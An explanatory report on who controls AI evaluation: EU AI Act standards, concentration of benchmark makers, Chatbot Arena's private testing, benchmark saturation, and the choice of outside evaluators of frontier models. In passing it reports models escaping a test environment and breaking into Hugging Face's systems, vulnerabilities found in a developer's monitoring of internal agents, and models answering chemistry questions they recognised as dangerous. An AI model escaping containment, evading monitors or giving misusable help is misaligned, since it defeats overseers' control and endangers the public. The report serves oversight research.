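The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 only partly fits the model. The Commission acted as the outsider who helped settle it, but it was not neutral because it was defending the AI Act. The two sides also compromised by revising the text line by line, which the model rules out. Delay can also have causes that do not involve anyone holding out. Commission officials blamed a shortage of expertise, and the Council of the EU's slides list the technical complexity of the standards, the time needed to build consensus, and the many experts who were new to writing standards.

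### The measures of autumn 2025

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delay with three exceptional measures. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards paused new proposals that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. Working groups must deal with the enquiry comments on the requested standards before they can start other work. The boards acknowledged that some of the paused proposals met market needs.

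At a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards adopted two further measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of "already-active experts" to complete six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. They also allowed the committee to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

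The drafting groups are the clearest case of a rule that favours early participants, because only people already active in the committee could join. Companies with staff already following the work had a better chance of a place than a charity that was still recruiting an expert. But requiring experience was a sensible way to finish a draft quickly, especially if newcomers had slowed the work. The rule was also broad enough to admit people who had joined three or four years after JTC 21 started.

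Some of the people with most influence over the drafts objected too. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several AI standards opposed the transfer of the drafts to handpicked experts. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note, reported warnings from committee members that the measures could undermine consensus. The measures gave power to whoever chose the members of the small groups. The early leaders would have had little reason to complain if the measures had simply entrenched them. JTC 21's chair then worked with the convenors and project leaders on a plan to take the concerns into account.

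CEN and CENELEC's ordinary rules already let a draft skip the formal vote when the enquiry vote is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes. The October measure, as ETUC described it, required only a positive enquiry vote, so a committee could change the text after the enquiry and publish it without a vote by national bodies on the final wording. That would favour participants still in the working group when it made the changes, since everyone else would lose their last chance to reject them.

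JTC 21 seems not to have skipped the formal approval vote for EN 18286, because CEN lists one that closed on 11 June 2026. Skipping it would have removed a safeguard and saved only two of the roughly 38 months between the Commission's first request and the standard's adoption. Twenty-nine of those months had passed by the time the working group agreed on its draft, so most of the delay came in the stage that the drafting groups dealt with.

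The pause on new proposals applied to everyone, but it affected newcomers more because established members had already had several years to get their subjects onto the programme. Anyone who arrived in late 2025 with a new subject had to wait, unless it fell within the Commission's request. The Commission still supported the boards' efforts to speed up the work, according to the next issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

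### Common specifications and the "twin track"

If the committee fails to deliver a suitable standard, the European Commission can write common specifications itself, which give companies another way to obtain the presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plan to do so, but it told the Ombudsman that it would reconsider if finished standards did not meet the Act's requirements.

In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, the power could make the Commission the outsider who ends a deadlock. It could speed up the committee without being used, because members who expect the Commission to step in have less to gain from holding out. The threat is weaker if the Commission has no plans to carry it out. The Commission has reasons to hesitate, since it wants standards that reflect agreement among industry and society and would need enough experts to write the specifications.

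Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, the chief executive of Beyond Reach Consulting, think the Commission should take charge of some standards from the start. Under their "twin track" proposal, summarised in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, standards bodies would continue to write standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications for products that affect many groups of people in different ways, particularly if those people's interests conflict with the provider's or the subject is politically contentious. Yeung considers the AI Act standards a good example of the second kind.

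The proposal would reduce the advantage of companies that joined JTC 21 early, because the committee would no longer write the text, and it would make clearer who was responsible for the result. But it would concentrate the final choice in one institution, whereas 29 countries now vote in the deciding count. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how open the Commission's process was. Yeung and Shaw call for public dialogue, wider participation, and further work on how to decide which standards belong on which track. Deciding this would be difficult because companies would have a reason to present a disputed subject as purely technical.

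### The postponement

EU legislators postponed most of the high-risk rules before the rest of the standards were ready. On 8 July 2026, less than a month before those rules were due to apply, they adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed them to December 2027. It gave high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028.

In the regulation, legislators attribute the delay to the late standards, the lack of common specifications and other guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities. They concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

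The postponement may also have made settling the remaining disputes less urgent. In the simplified war of attrition, halving the monthly cost of waiting from 0.25 to 0.125 doubles the average delay from 8 months to 16. Members of JTC 21 who disliked a draft now had more time to argue over it before companies needed it. Some may have preferred the later date, although nobody has shown that any member stalled on purpose. To prevent further delays, the legislators called on the Commission to ensure that standards, guidance or other support were ready in time.

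The same regulation gives the first cited standards an advantage over later ones. It requires the Commission to request new standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time. The legislators want these to build on the harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, and EN 18286 was the first cited for the AI Act. An expert who joins the work now may be able to influence how medical device makers apply EN 18286, but its basic text may stay the same until its first review, due by 2031, unless the committee revises it early.

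## Whether a few institutions set the tests

Benchmarks spread through use, without the enquiry and vote that EN 18286 had to pass. Many never catch on. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected 3,765 benchmarks for language and image processing in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), and only about half had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10 percent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90 percent.

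Benchmarking began with a government agency's decision. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted to know whether the AI research it funded was making progress, after years of researchers promising too much. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which research teams worked on the same narrowly defined problem with the same public data, and DARPA judged their systems on unseen data. DARPA had the money and authority to make this the norm, while most later benchmarks had no such backer and had to attract users.

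Early luck can influence which benchmarks succeed. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared benchmarks to viral social media posts, because early attention and citations bring more of both. A benchmark can also become popular because an influential paper happens to use it. To see how much the choice of test matters, Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 language models by their scores on four of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark, repeating this for every possible set of four. Six different models came first across the 70 sets.

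This resembles Arthur's model, in which chance gives one option an early lead. But if chance alone decided which benchmarks succeed, the leading ones should come from many different institutions.

### Measuring concentration

The first section measured concentration with the Herfindahl index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the participants' shares. Studies of benchmarks also use the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. It is the average gap between the shares of two participants picked at random, with the same one allowed twice, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one participant out of many has everything.

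If one institution has 60 percent of the influence over AI testing and four others have 10 percent each, the average share is 20 percent. The average gap between shares is 16 points, counting each institution's zero gap with itself. The Gini coefficient is this gap divided by twice the average share, 16 / 40, or 0.40. The HHI is also 0.40 (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), but the two measures can differ in other cases.

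| Who has the influence | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Two institutions with 50% each | 0 | 0.50 |
| One with 60% and four with 10% each | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same five, plus five with none | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Adding five institutions whose benchmarks nobody uses raises the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.70, even though the leading institution has no more power than before. The Gini coefficient can also be 0 when only two institutions decide everything, if they have equal shares. The HHI is therefore a better measure of whether a few institutions dominate, while the Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole group.

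### Who makes the benchmarks

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, compared the institutions that make language models with those that make benchmarks. They used 418 models from a Stanford database and a registry of 248 benchmarks kept by Evidently AI. Of these benchmarks, 134 met their requirements for a public paper, code and data under an open licence.

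Each benchmark gets an authority score based on its citations in research papers and its stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like. The score is log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars). The logarithms reduce the influence of a few famous benchmarks, so a benchmark with 9,999 citations scores only twice as much as one with 99 if neither has any stars. Each benchmark's score is then split equally among its authors' institutions. If Google and Stanford researchers write a benchmark together, each institution gets half, however many authors it contributed.

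Among 424 institutions, the top three had 31, 9.4 and 8.3 percent of the total authority, about 49 percent together. The top ten had more than 60 percent, and the Gini coefficient was 0.89. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83 percent of the benchmarks. The most prolific developer made only about 17 percent of the models, and Cebrian and colleagues concluded that influence over testing was more concentrated than the production of models.

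The comparison with models is weak because it sets a score based on popularity against a simple count, in which a little-used model from a start-up matters as much as GPT-4. Weighting models by use would probably have made their production look more concentrated too.

The benchmark figures also contradict one another. An institution with 31 percent of the authority contributes 0.31², or 0.096, to the HHI on its own, and the next two bring the total to at least 0.112. But Cebrian and colleagues report an HHI of 0.042 for institutions. A separate table, which tests whether giving newer benchmarks more weight changes the results, starts from yet another set of figures.

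| Reported figures | What they imply |
|---|---|
| Top three shares of 31%, 9.4% and 8.3% | An HHI of at least 0.112 |
| HHI of 0.042 | A top share of at most 20.5% |
| HHI of 0.020 and Gini of 0.675 | A top share of at most 14.1% |

The 31 percent share is also hard to believe because an institution would need sole credit for about 42 of the 134 benchmarks, at average scores, to reach it, since the logarithms make benchmarks' scores fairly similar. The chart of institutions' shares includes a category for unknown affiliations, and treating all of those as one institution would exaggerate concentration. The Gini of 0.89 may also come from a different measure, since a chart of the number of benchmarks per country has a Gini of 0.889.

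The affiliations are uncertain. Cebrian and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where each author worked in the year of publication, and used the first line of its answer. When a model lacks this information, it may name a famous institution, which would inflate the leaders' shares. Counting variant names for one institution separately would lower those shares, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they merged these names.

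### What survives

The order of the leading institutions is more reliable than their exact shares. It did not change when Cebrian and colleagues gave GitHub stars no weight or doubled their weight. When they adjusted for the age of benchmarks, the Gini coefficient fell by 4 to 14 percent, but at least seven of the top ten stayed the same. The finding that three countries dominate is probably reliable too, since guessing an author's country is easier than guessing their employer. But the registry favours well-documented projects in English, so it may miss benchmarks from elsewhere.

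An older study with better data, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), supports the general picture. It counted 43,140 uses of datasets in machine learning papers and identified institutions from a database of academic publications. More than half of the uses involved datasets from twelve institutions, and the Gini coefficient for institutions had risen above 0.80 in the most recent years studied. Within the typical research area, such as face recognition, the coefficient for individual datasets was 0.60 by 2020. The data cover machine learning as a whole and mostly predate today's language models, but dataset use was already clearly concentrated on a few institutions.

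Dividing 1 by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) gives the number of equally influential institutions that would produce the same concentration. For language model benchmarks, that number is at most nine if Cebrian and colleagues' shares for the top three institutions are right, and 24 if their HHI of 0.042 is right. Either way, a small part of the 424 institutions accounts for most of the influence. Concentration seemed to fall by about 14 percent a year, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

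The authority score measures how much attention a benchmark gets, which is not quite the same as whether testers run it. Only three of the score's top 20 benchmarks were among the core tests of HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite, and none were in the newer version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The evidence on safety is even thinner, since only 13 of the 134 benchmarks dealt specifically with fairness or bias, and 4 with toxic language.

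Cebrian and colleagues described concentrated benchmarks as useful infrastructure for coordination, with some drawbacks. Google's charitable arm paid for part of the work but had no role in the analysis. Koch and colleagues also saw advantages. Rich institutions pay to build datasets that poorer ones can then use, and some datasets require medical records or driving logs that few organisations can get. Both explanations are plausible, but we cannot tell from a count of who leads whether users benefit from such a large lead.

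### Whether new benchmarks reduce concentration

Cebrian and colleagues used a simulation to explore why attention concentrates. Evaluators arrive one at a time, and each either picks an existing benchmark or, with a small probability, publishes a new one. A benchmark with four times as many past uses as another is eight times as likely to be the next choice, before a penalty for overuse is applied. Each use adds a point of "over-fit debt", which represents the suspicion that developers have tuned their models to the test, and the debt fades while evaluators use other tests. At the highest penalty in the simulation, 20 points of debt cut a benchmark's appeal by 63 percent.

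When evaluators published almost no new benchmarks, one benchmark took nearly all the attention, however large the penalty for overuse. Once about one evaluator in 10,000 published a new one, the HHI, a measure of concentration, fell below 0.2 and stayed low at almost any penalty. Cebrian and colleagues concluded that new benchmarks reduce concentration much more than distrust of overused ones does.

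However, each run lasted 10,000 steps, so at that threshold it would produce about one new benchmark on average. Five equally popular benchmarks have an HHI of exactly 0.2, so a lower figure takes at least six, and most of those must have existed at the start. The description of the simulation does not give the starting number, even though the result depends on it. At the highest rate tested, a run would produce about 20 new benchmarks, which could plausibly lower the HHI on their own.

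Researchers don't necessarily use the new benchmarks they have, and attention still concentrated on a few as more were published. In the typical research area that Koch and colleagues studied, 62.5 percent of the datasets in use had been created for that area, but papers used datasets borrowed from other areas 57.8 percent of the time.

The simulation also leaves out which institutions make the new benchmarks, so it can't show whether turnover spreads influence among them. The simulated concentration would fall just as much if Google published every new benchmark as if 20 universities did, although Google would then control all the new tests.

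### Unequal access to a popular leaderboard

An institution can also gain from a test that somebody else runs. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. Journalists and developers soon treated the leaderboard as the main ranking of chatbots.

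Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few large developers privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories in the period they examined.

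Publishing only the best score is an advantage even if all the versions are equally good, because luck affects every score. If luck typically moves a score by about 10 points in either direction, as the published margins of error roughly imply, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

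They also found that developers received very different amounts of data. Google's models had received 19.2 percent of all the Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had received 29.7 percent between them. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with 70 percent Arena data instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Popularity on the leaderboard could therefore help a developer build a model that does better on it.

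LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped. The experiment therefore shows how much luck can affect a rank, but not how large the bias is in practice. LMArena estimated that the advantage was only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that the simulated gains depended on how much variation Singh and colleagues had assumed. Their paper estimates a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text.

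LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9 percent of the leaderboard, not 8.8 percent. The 8.8 percent figure covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the total in Singh and colleagues' data is 38.6 percent, so the two sides hardly differ on this point.

LMArena said that its access policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It said larger laboratories "naturally submit more models because they develop more models", and confirmed that it shows the best models to users more often. Rules that were the same for everyone therefore gave the richest developers the most tests and the most data, as expected under the resources account.

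Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that users saw its model less often than others. LMArena needs people to trust its rankings. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, to label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not promise to publish the scores of every private test, which was Singh and colleagues' main demand. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and still included the finding of 27 private versions.

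### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark's success can also end its usefulness. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that the more heavily cited ones tended to be more saturated, although age and exposure seemed to explain this better than popularity alone. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that discusses the same study, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 42.9 percent of those less than two years old and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

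MMLU is now much less useful for ranking the best models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models had scored above 90 percent, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had no reported MMLU score. Developers may also leave out a score because the test is expensive to run or the result is unflattering, so a missing score does not prove that the test has become too easy.

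SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was a leading benchmark for about 18 months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a corrected version of an earlier benchmark by university researchers, and it soon became a regular part of model launches. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's post *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), a Chinese version of the announcement, explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI had checked the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had tests that rejected correct answers.

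At least 16 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would have been about 84 percent, and the leading model was already close to that. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, some models had also seen the problems during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

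Nine months later, OpenAI had changed its preferred tests again. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra that cover nine benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench-Science, BenchCAD and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. MMLU and both versions of SWE-bench were missing. A developer can evidently drop a benchmark within a year, even one it has recommended to others, which makes lock-in to any single test unlikely.

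Safety tests also become outdated. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks about potentially dangerous biology no longer provided useful information about the leading models, though a set of harder tasks still did.

Faults are more common in safety tests than in most others. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent look for errors in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems in 25.7 percent of all tasks, 42.2 percent of safety and alignment tasks, and 13.2 percent of mathematics tasks. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, whereas many safety tests use another AI model or a list of criteria to judge a written response, and these judgements can be unreliable.

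The agent makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues compared its findings for one benchmark with repairs the maintainers had made independently, 58 percent matched exactly and 71 percent matched at least in part. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real faults that the maintainers missed. The true fault rates are probably lower than the reported ones, but the agent's mistakes are less likely to account for the large gap between safety and mathematics.

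### Who makes the replacements

Tests can change quickly while their makers stay the same. The table shows some prominent successions, which are not a random sample.

| Earlier test | Its maker | Later test | Its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI |
| GDPval | OpenAI | GDPval v2 | OpenAI |
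| GDPval | OpenAI | GDPx | SemiAnalysis |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize Foundation | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation |

MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, are credited to different makers, but Hendrycks is connected to both. He worked on MMLU, and he directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit organisation that helped make Humanity's Last Exam. He also shared first place in Cebrian and colleagues' ranking of the best-connected benchmark authors. His reputation from earlier tests may have helped the later one, or he may be good at making them.

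Newcomers have also gained influence. The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026 as a more realistic alternative to OpenAI's test of professional work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Scale AI, which builds tests for companies and governments, had no part in MMLU but helped make two of the later tests in the table, SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. CAIS was its partner on Humanity's Last Exam. SWE-bench Pro benefited from OpenAI's recommendation. CAIS then began tracking it on a public dashboard intended to inform discussions about AI safety, according to its own *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

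According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), most makers of frontier tests have employment, funding or access ties to the developers whose models they evaluate. This gives the makers a reason to avoid offending those developers, though the ties don't prove that a test is biased.

Even an independent maker does not fully control how its test is used. In September 2026, OpenAI chose to advertise a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation chose. That score relied on special software around the model that rival developers could not use. With the test's standard software, the model scored 62.7 percent, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

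### How Scale AI came to build DualChem

Governments can also have tests built for them. For example, Scale AI built DualChem with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. DualChem measures how much a model helps people with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses.

In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, says the idea grew out of the company's contact with the centre in its earliest days. Scale knew how to build tests, and the government had expertise in the risks. In February 2025 they announced a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal body and a company do research together. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry.

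Chemistry experts selected DualChem's 600 questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about 50 percent correctly on average. The best model answered about 67 percent correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified that an answer could be misused, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

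The partnership fits the lock-in account in one respect, because Scale was talking to the centre from the beginning. But Scale's ability to recruit experts and test 30 models also mattered, and a poorer organisation with the same early contact might not have won the work. FedScoop's article mentions no competing bids, so it is impossible to tell whether another organisation would have built a better test. Scale itself is the source for how the partnership began.

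The government picked the subject, but the questions and the experts' ratings of danger determine what counts as a bad result. Scale has kept the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. That should help DualChem stay useful longer than a public benchmark, but it also prevents outsiders from checking it for the kinds of faults that Wang and colleagues found in published safety tests. CAISSI could reduce this problem by having another organisation review the questions in confidence.

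Fenkell hopes the project will be a "blueprint" and said Scale could easily build similar tests in any area the government cares about. If CAISI accepts, Scale will start each new test with a working method and government contacts that a competitor would have to develop from scratch.

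## Who chooses the evaluators of frontier models

Because outsiders need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model or examine the company systems around it, developers usually choose their own evaluators.

### The usual arrangement

Outside evaluators test a model either because its developer agrees to let them or because it pays them to. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that in both cases the developer largely determines what the evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and which results become public. Payment creates a conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator may also have to accept limits on what it can report.

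Developers' safety policies let them decide when to use outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise of external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's promise to use outsiders "when available and feasible". According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the details are in individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

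Evaluators often get only black-box access, so they can question a model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. They may also have very little time. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

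Researchers without an invitation can test the public version of a model, but its safeguards may hide what it can do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research on people who probe models without permission, some of whom could lose their access or face legal threats.

Developers have good reason to be careful about which evaluators they admit. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks from outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and accidental leaks. Google supported their study, but the risks are real, and they grow as evaluators see more of a model's internal workings. These risks are a reason to admit only evaluators with good security, but they don't show that developers should choose the evaluators, since government inspectors already examine banks and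 nuclear plants on site.

### How often the same evaluators appear

Four publications from 2026 name outside evaluators and the model or company system each evaluator examined: the two papers by Charnock and different groups of colleagues, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Together they name 11 assessments from 2025 and 2026, counting two evaluators of the same model as two assessments.

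| Evaluator | What it examined | Assessments | First in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and a hacking incident at OpenAI | 4 | 2025 |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 | 3 | 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2025 |
| Redwood Research | The same incident at OpenAI | 1 | 2026 |
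| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 2026 |

The top three evaluators account for nine of the 11 assessments. The Herfindahl index is 0.26, about the same as if four evaluators shared the work equally. All three entered the field early. METR, an American non-profit, began as part of the Alignment Research Center and tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Apollo Research and the British institute both started in 2023.

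The sample is small and not random. Eight of the 11 assessments concern OpenAI, whose playbook supplied many of the examples, and none concerns Google, Meta or xAI. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often mention evaluators that these publications leave out, so a count of every system card would probably show less concentration.

Early evaluators could dominate because past access helps them get more access, or because few others can do the work. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Under either explanation, METR and Apollo would keep appearing as evaluators.

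In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, at Anthropic. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. When Anthropic announced a lasting partnership of this kind in September, it chose Accenture, a consulting firm that also had a contract to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Under a strict lock-in account, METR would have received another contract. The resources account fits better, because Accenture was a rich latecomer with thousands of consultants and an existing commercial relationship with Anthropic. METR may not have wanted the role, though, since it says it takes no payment from AI companies.

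### Bargaining power and conflicts of interest

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. It got four and had to narrow its assessment. SecureBio disclosed the shortened time under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions that evaluators need. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often takes at least 20 business days.

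Suppose an evaluator has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw on each day of testing. Its chance of having found the flaw would be 34 percent after four days and 88 percent after 20. The real odds depend on the flaw and the evaluator, but if an evaluator finds nothing, a reader of the final report cannot easily tell whether the model was safe or the evaluator ran out of time.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said this is because the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator refuses a developer's terms, the developer can replace it or release the model without one, while the evaluator loses its access and perhaps its purpose.

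Evaluators could improve their position by refusing bad terms together. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce, share a standard called AEF-1, which asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The Forum has also set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. But SecureBio went ahead with an evaluation despite having only a fifth of the time that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. The standard helped the public find out about the problem, but it didn't give SecureBio the power to prevent it.

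Evaluators also depend on developers in ways that do not involve fees. METR disclosed that its work with developers' unreleased models and its free computing power for using their products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people involved in the evaluation covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it controls its own research methods and has recently adopted a policy on conflicts of interest.

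An evaluator that makes disclosures like METR's looks worse than one that discloses nothing. Accenture's and Anthropic's press releases did not mention that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products. When NPR asked both companies about the arrangement, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, argued that some ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. This partly supports the coordination account, since a small field can explain why evaluators know the developers' staff. It does not explain why the developers should decide how long an evaluation lasts.

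### Embedded evaluators and the September pledge

METR's assessment at Anthropic in March 2026 lasted three weeks. One METR employee attacked part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two organizations could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

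Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings just because they made it look bad. An evaluator that came to know the developer's systems well through this work would be better at investigating the next incident, but also harder to replace.

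On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Each agreed to four measures:

- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor to assess them
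- an independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed

The commitments in the tech companies' AI accord are voluntary. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or which standards they will use. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had previously promised to.

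The companies appear to be choosing the auditors themselves. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to hire one by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January 2027. A new evaluator would struggle to recruit staff, pass security checks and negotiate a contract in four weeks, so the December deadline favours evaluators that have already worked with the companies and large consulting firms with available staff.

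Once the auditors are in place, their contracts may influence any later law. The accord mentions that legislators might turn its steps into regulations. Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole field, that early customs on access and disclosure act as "soft law" and affect what governments can realistically demand later. This is the best argument here that early choices get locked in, because a company that has negotiated a contract on its own terms has something to lose from stricter rules.

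### Nine criteria for assigning the work

Several groups have proposed rules that would make the choice of evaluator depend less on the developer. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, considers who should design tests, which is closely linked to who should run them. It distinguishes four options: a government institute can build a test itself, hire experts to build it jointly, give grants to outsiders who work independently, or leave the work to AI companies. Scale AI's DualChem test is an example of joint development.

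Their nine criteria concern either the risk or the testing method. The table lists the main ones.

| Concerns | Criterion | What it means for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Expertise | The evaluator needs to know the field, such as virology |
| Risk | Sensitive information | Classified material favours government institutes |
| Risk | Urgency | If harm could come soon, speed matters more |
| Risk | Incentives to prevent harm | The worse the possible harm, the less a conflict of interest is tolerable |
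| Method | Access to the model | Some methods work only with access to its internals |
| Method | Cost | The evaluator must be able to pay for staff, data and computing |
| Method | Technical skill | The evaluator must be able to draw out what the model can do |
| Method | Ease of checking | If others can verify a test, a conflict of interest matters less |

Choosing an evaluator then means identifying everyone with the skills, security clearances, access and money to do the work, and deciding which of them is most suitable. Suitability depends on who would be fastest, who is independent enough for the risk, and whether a public body would notice if a biased evaluator produced a bad test.

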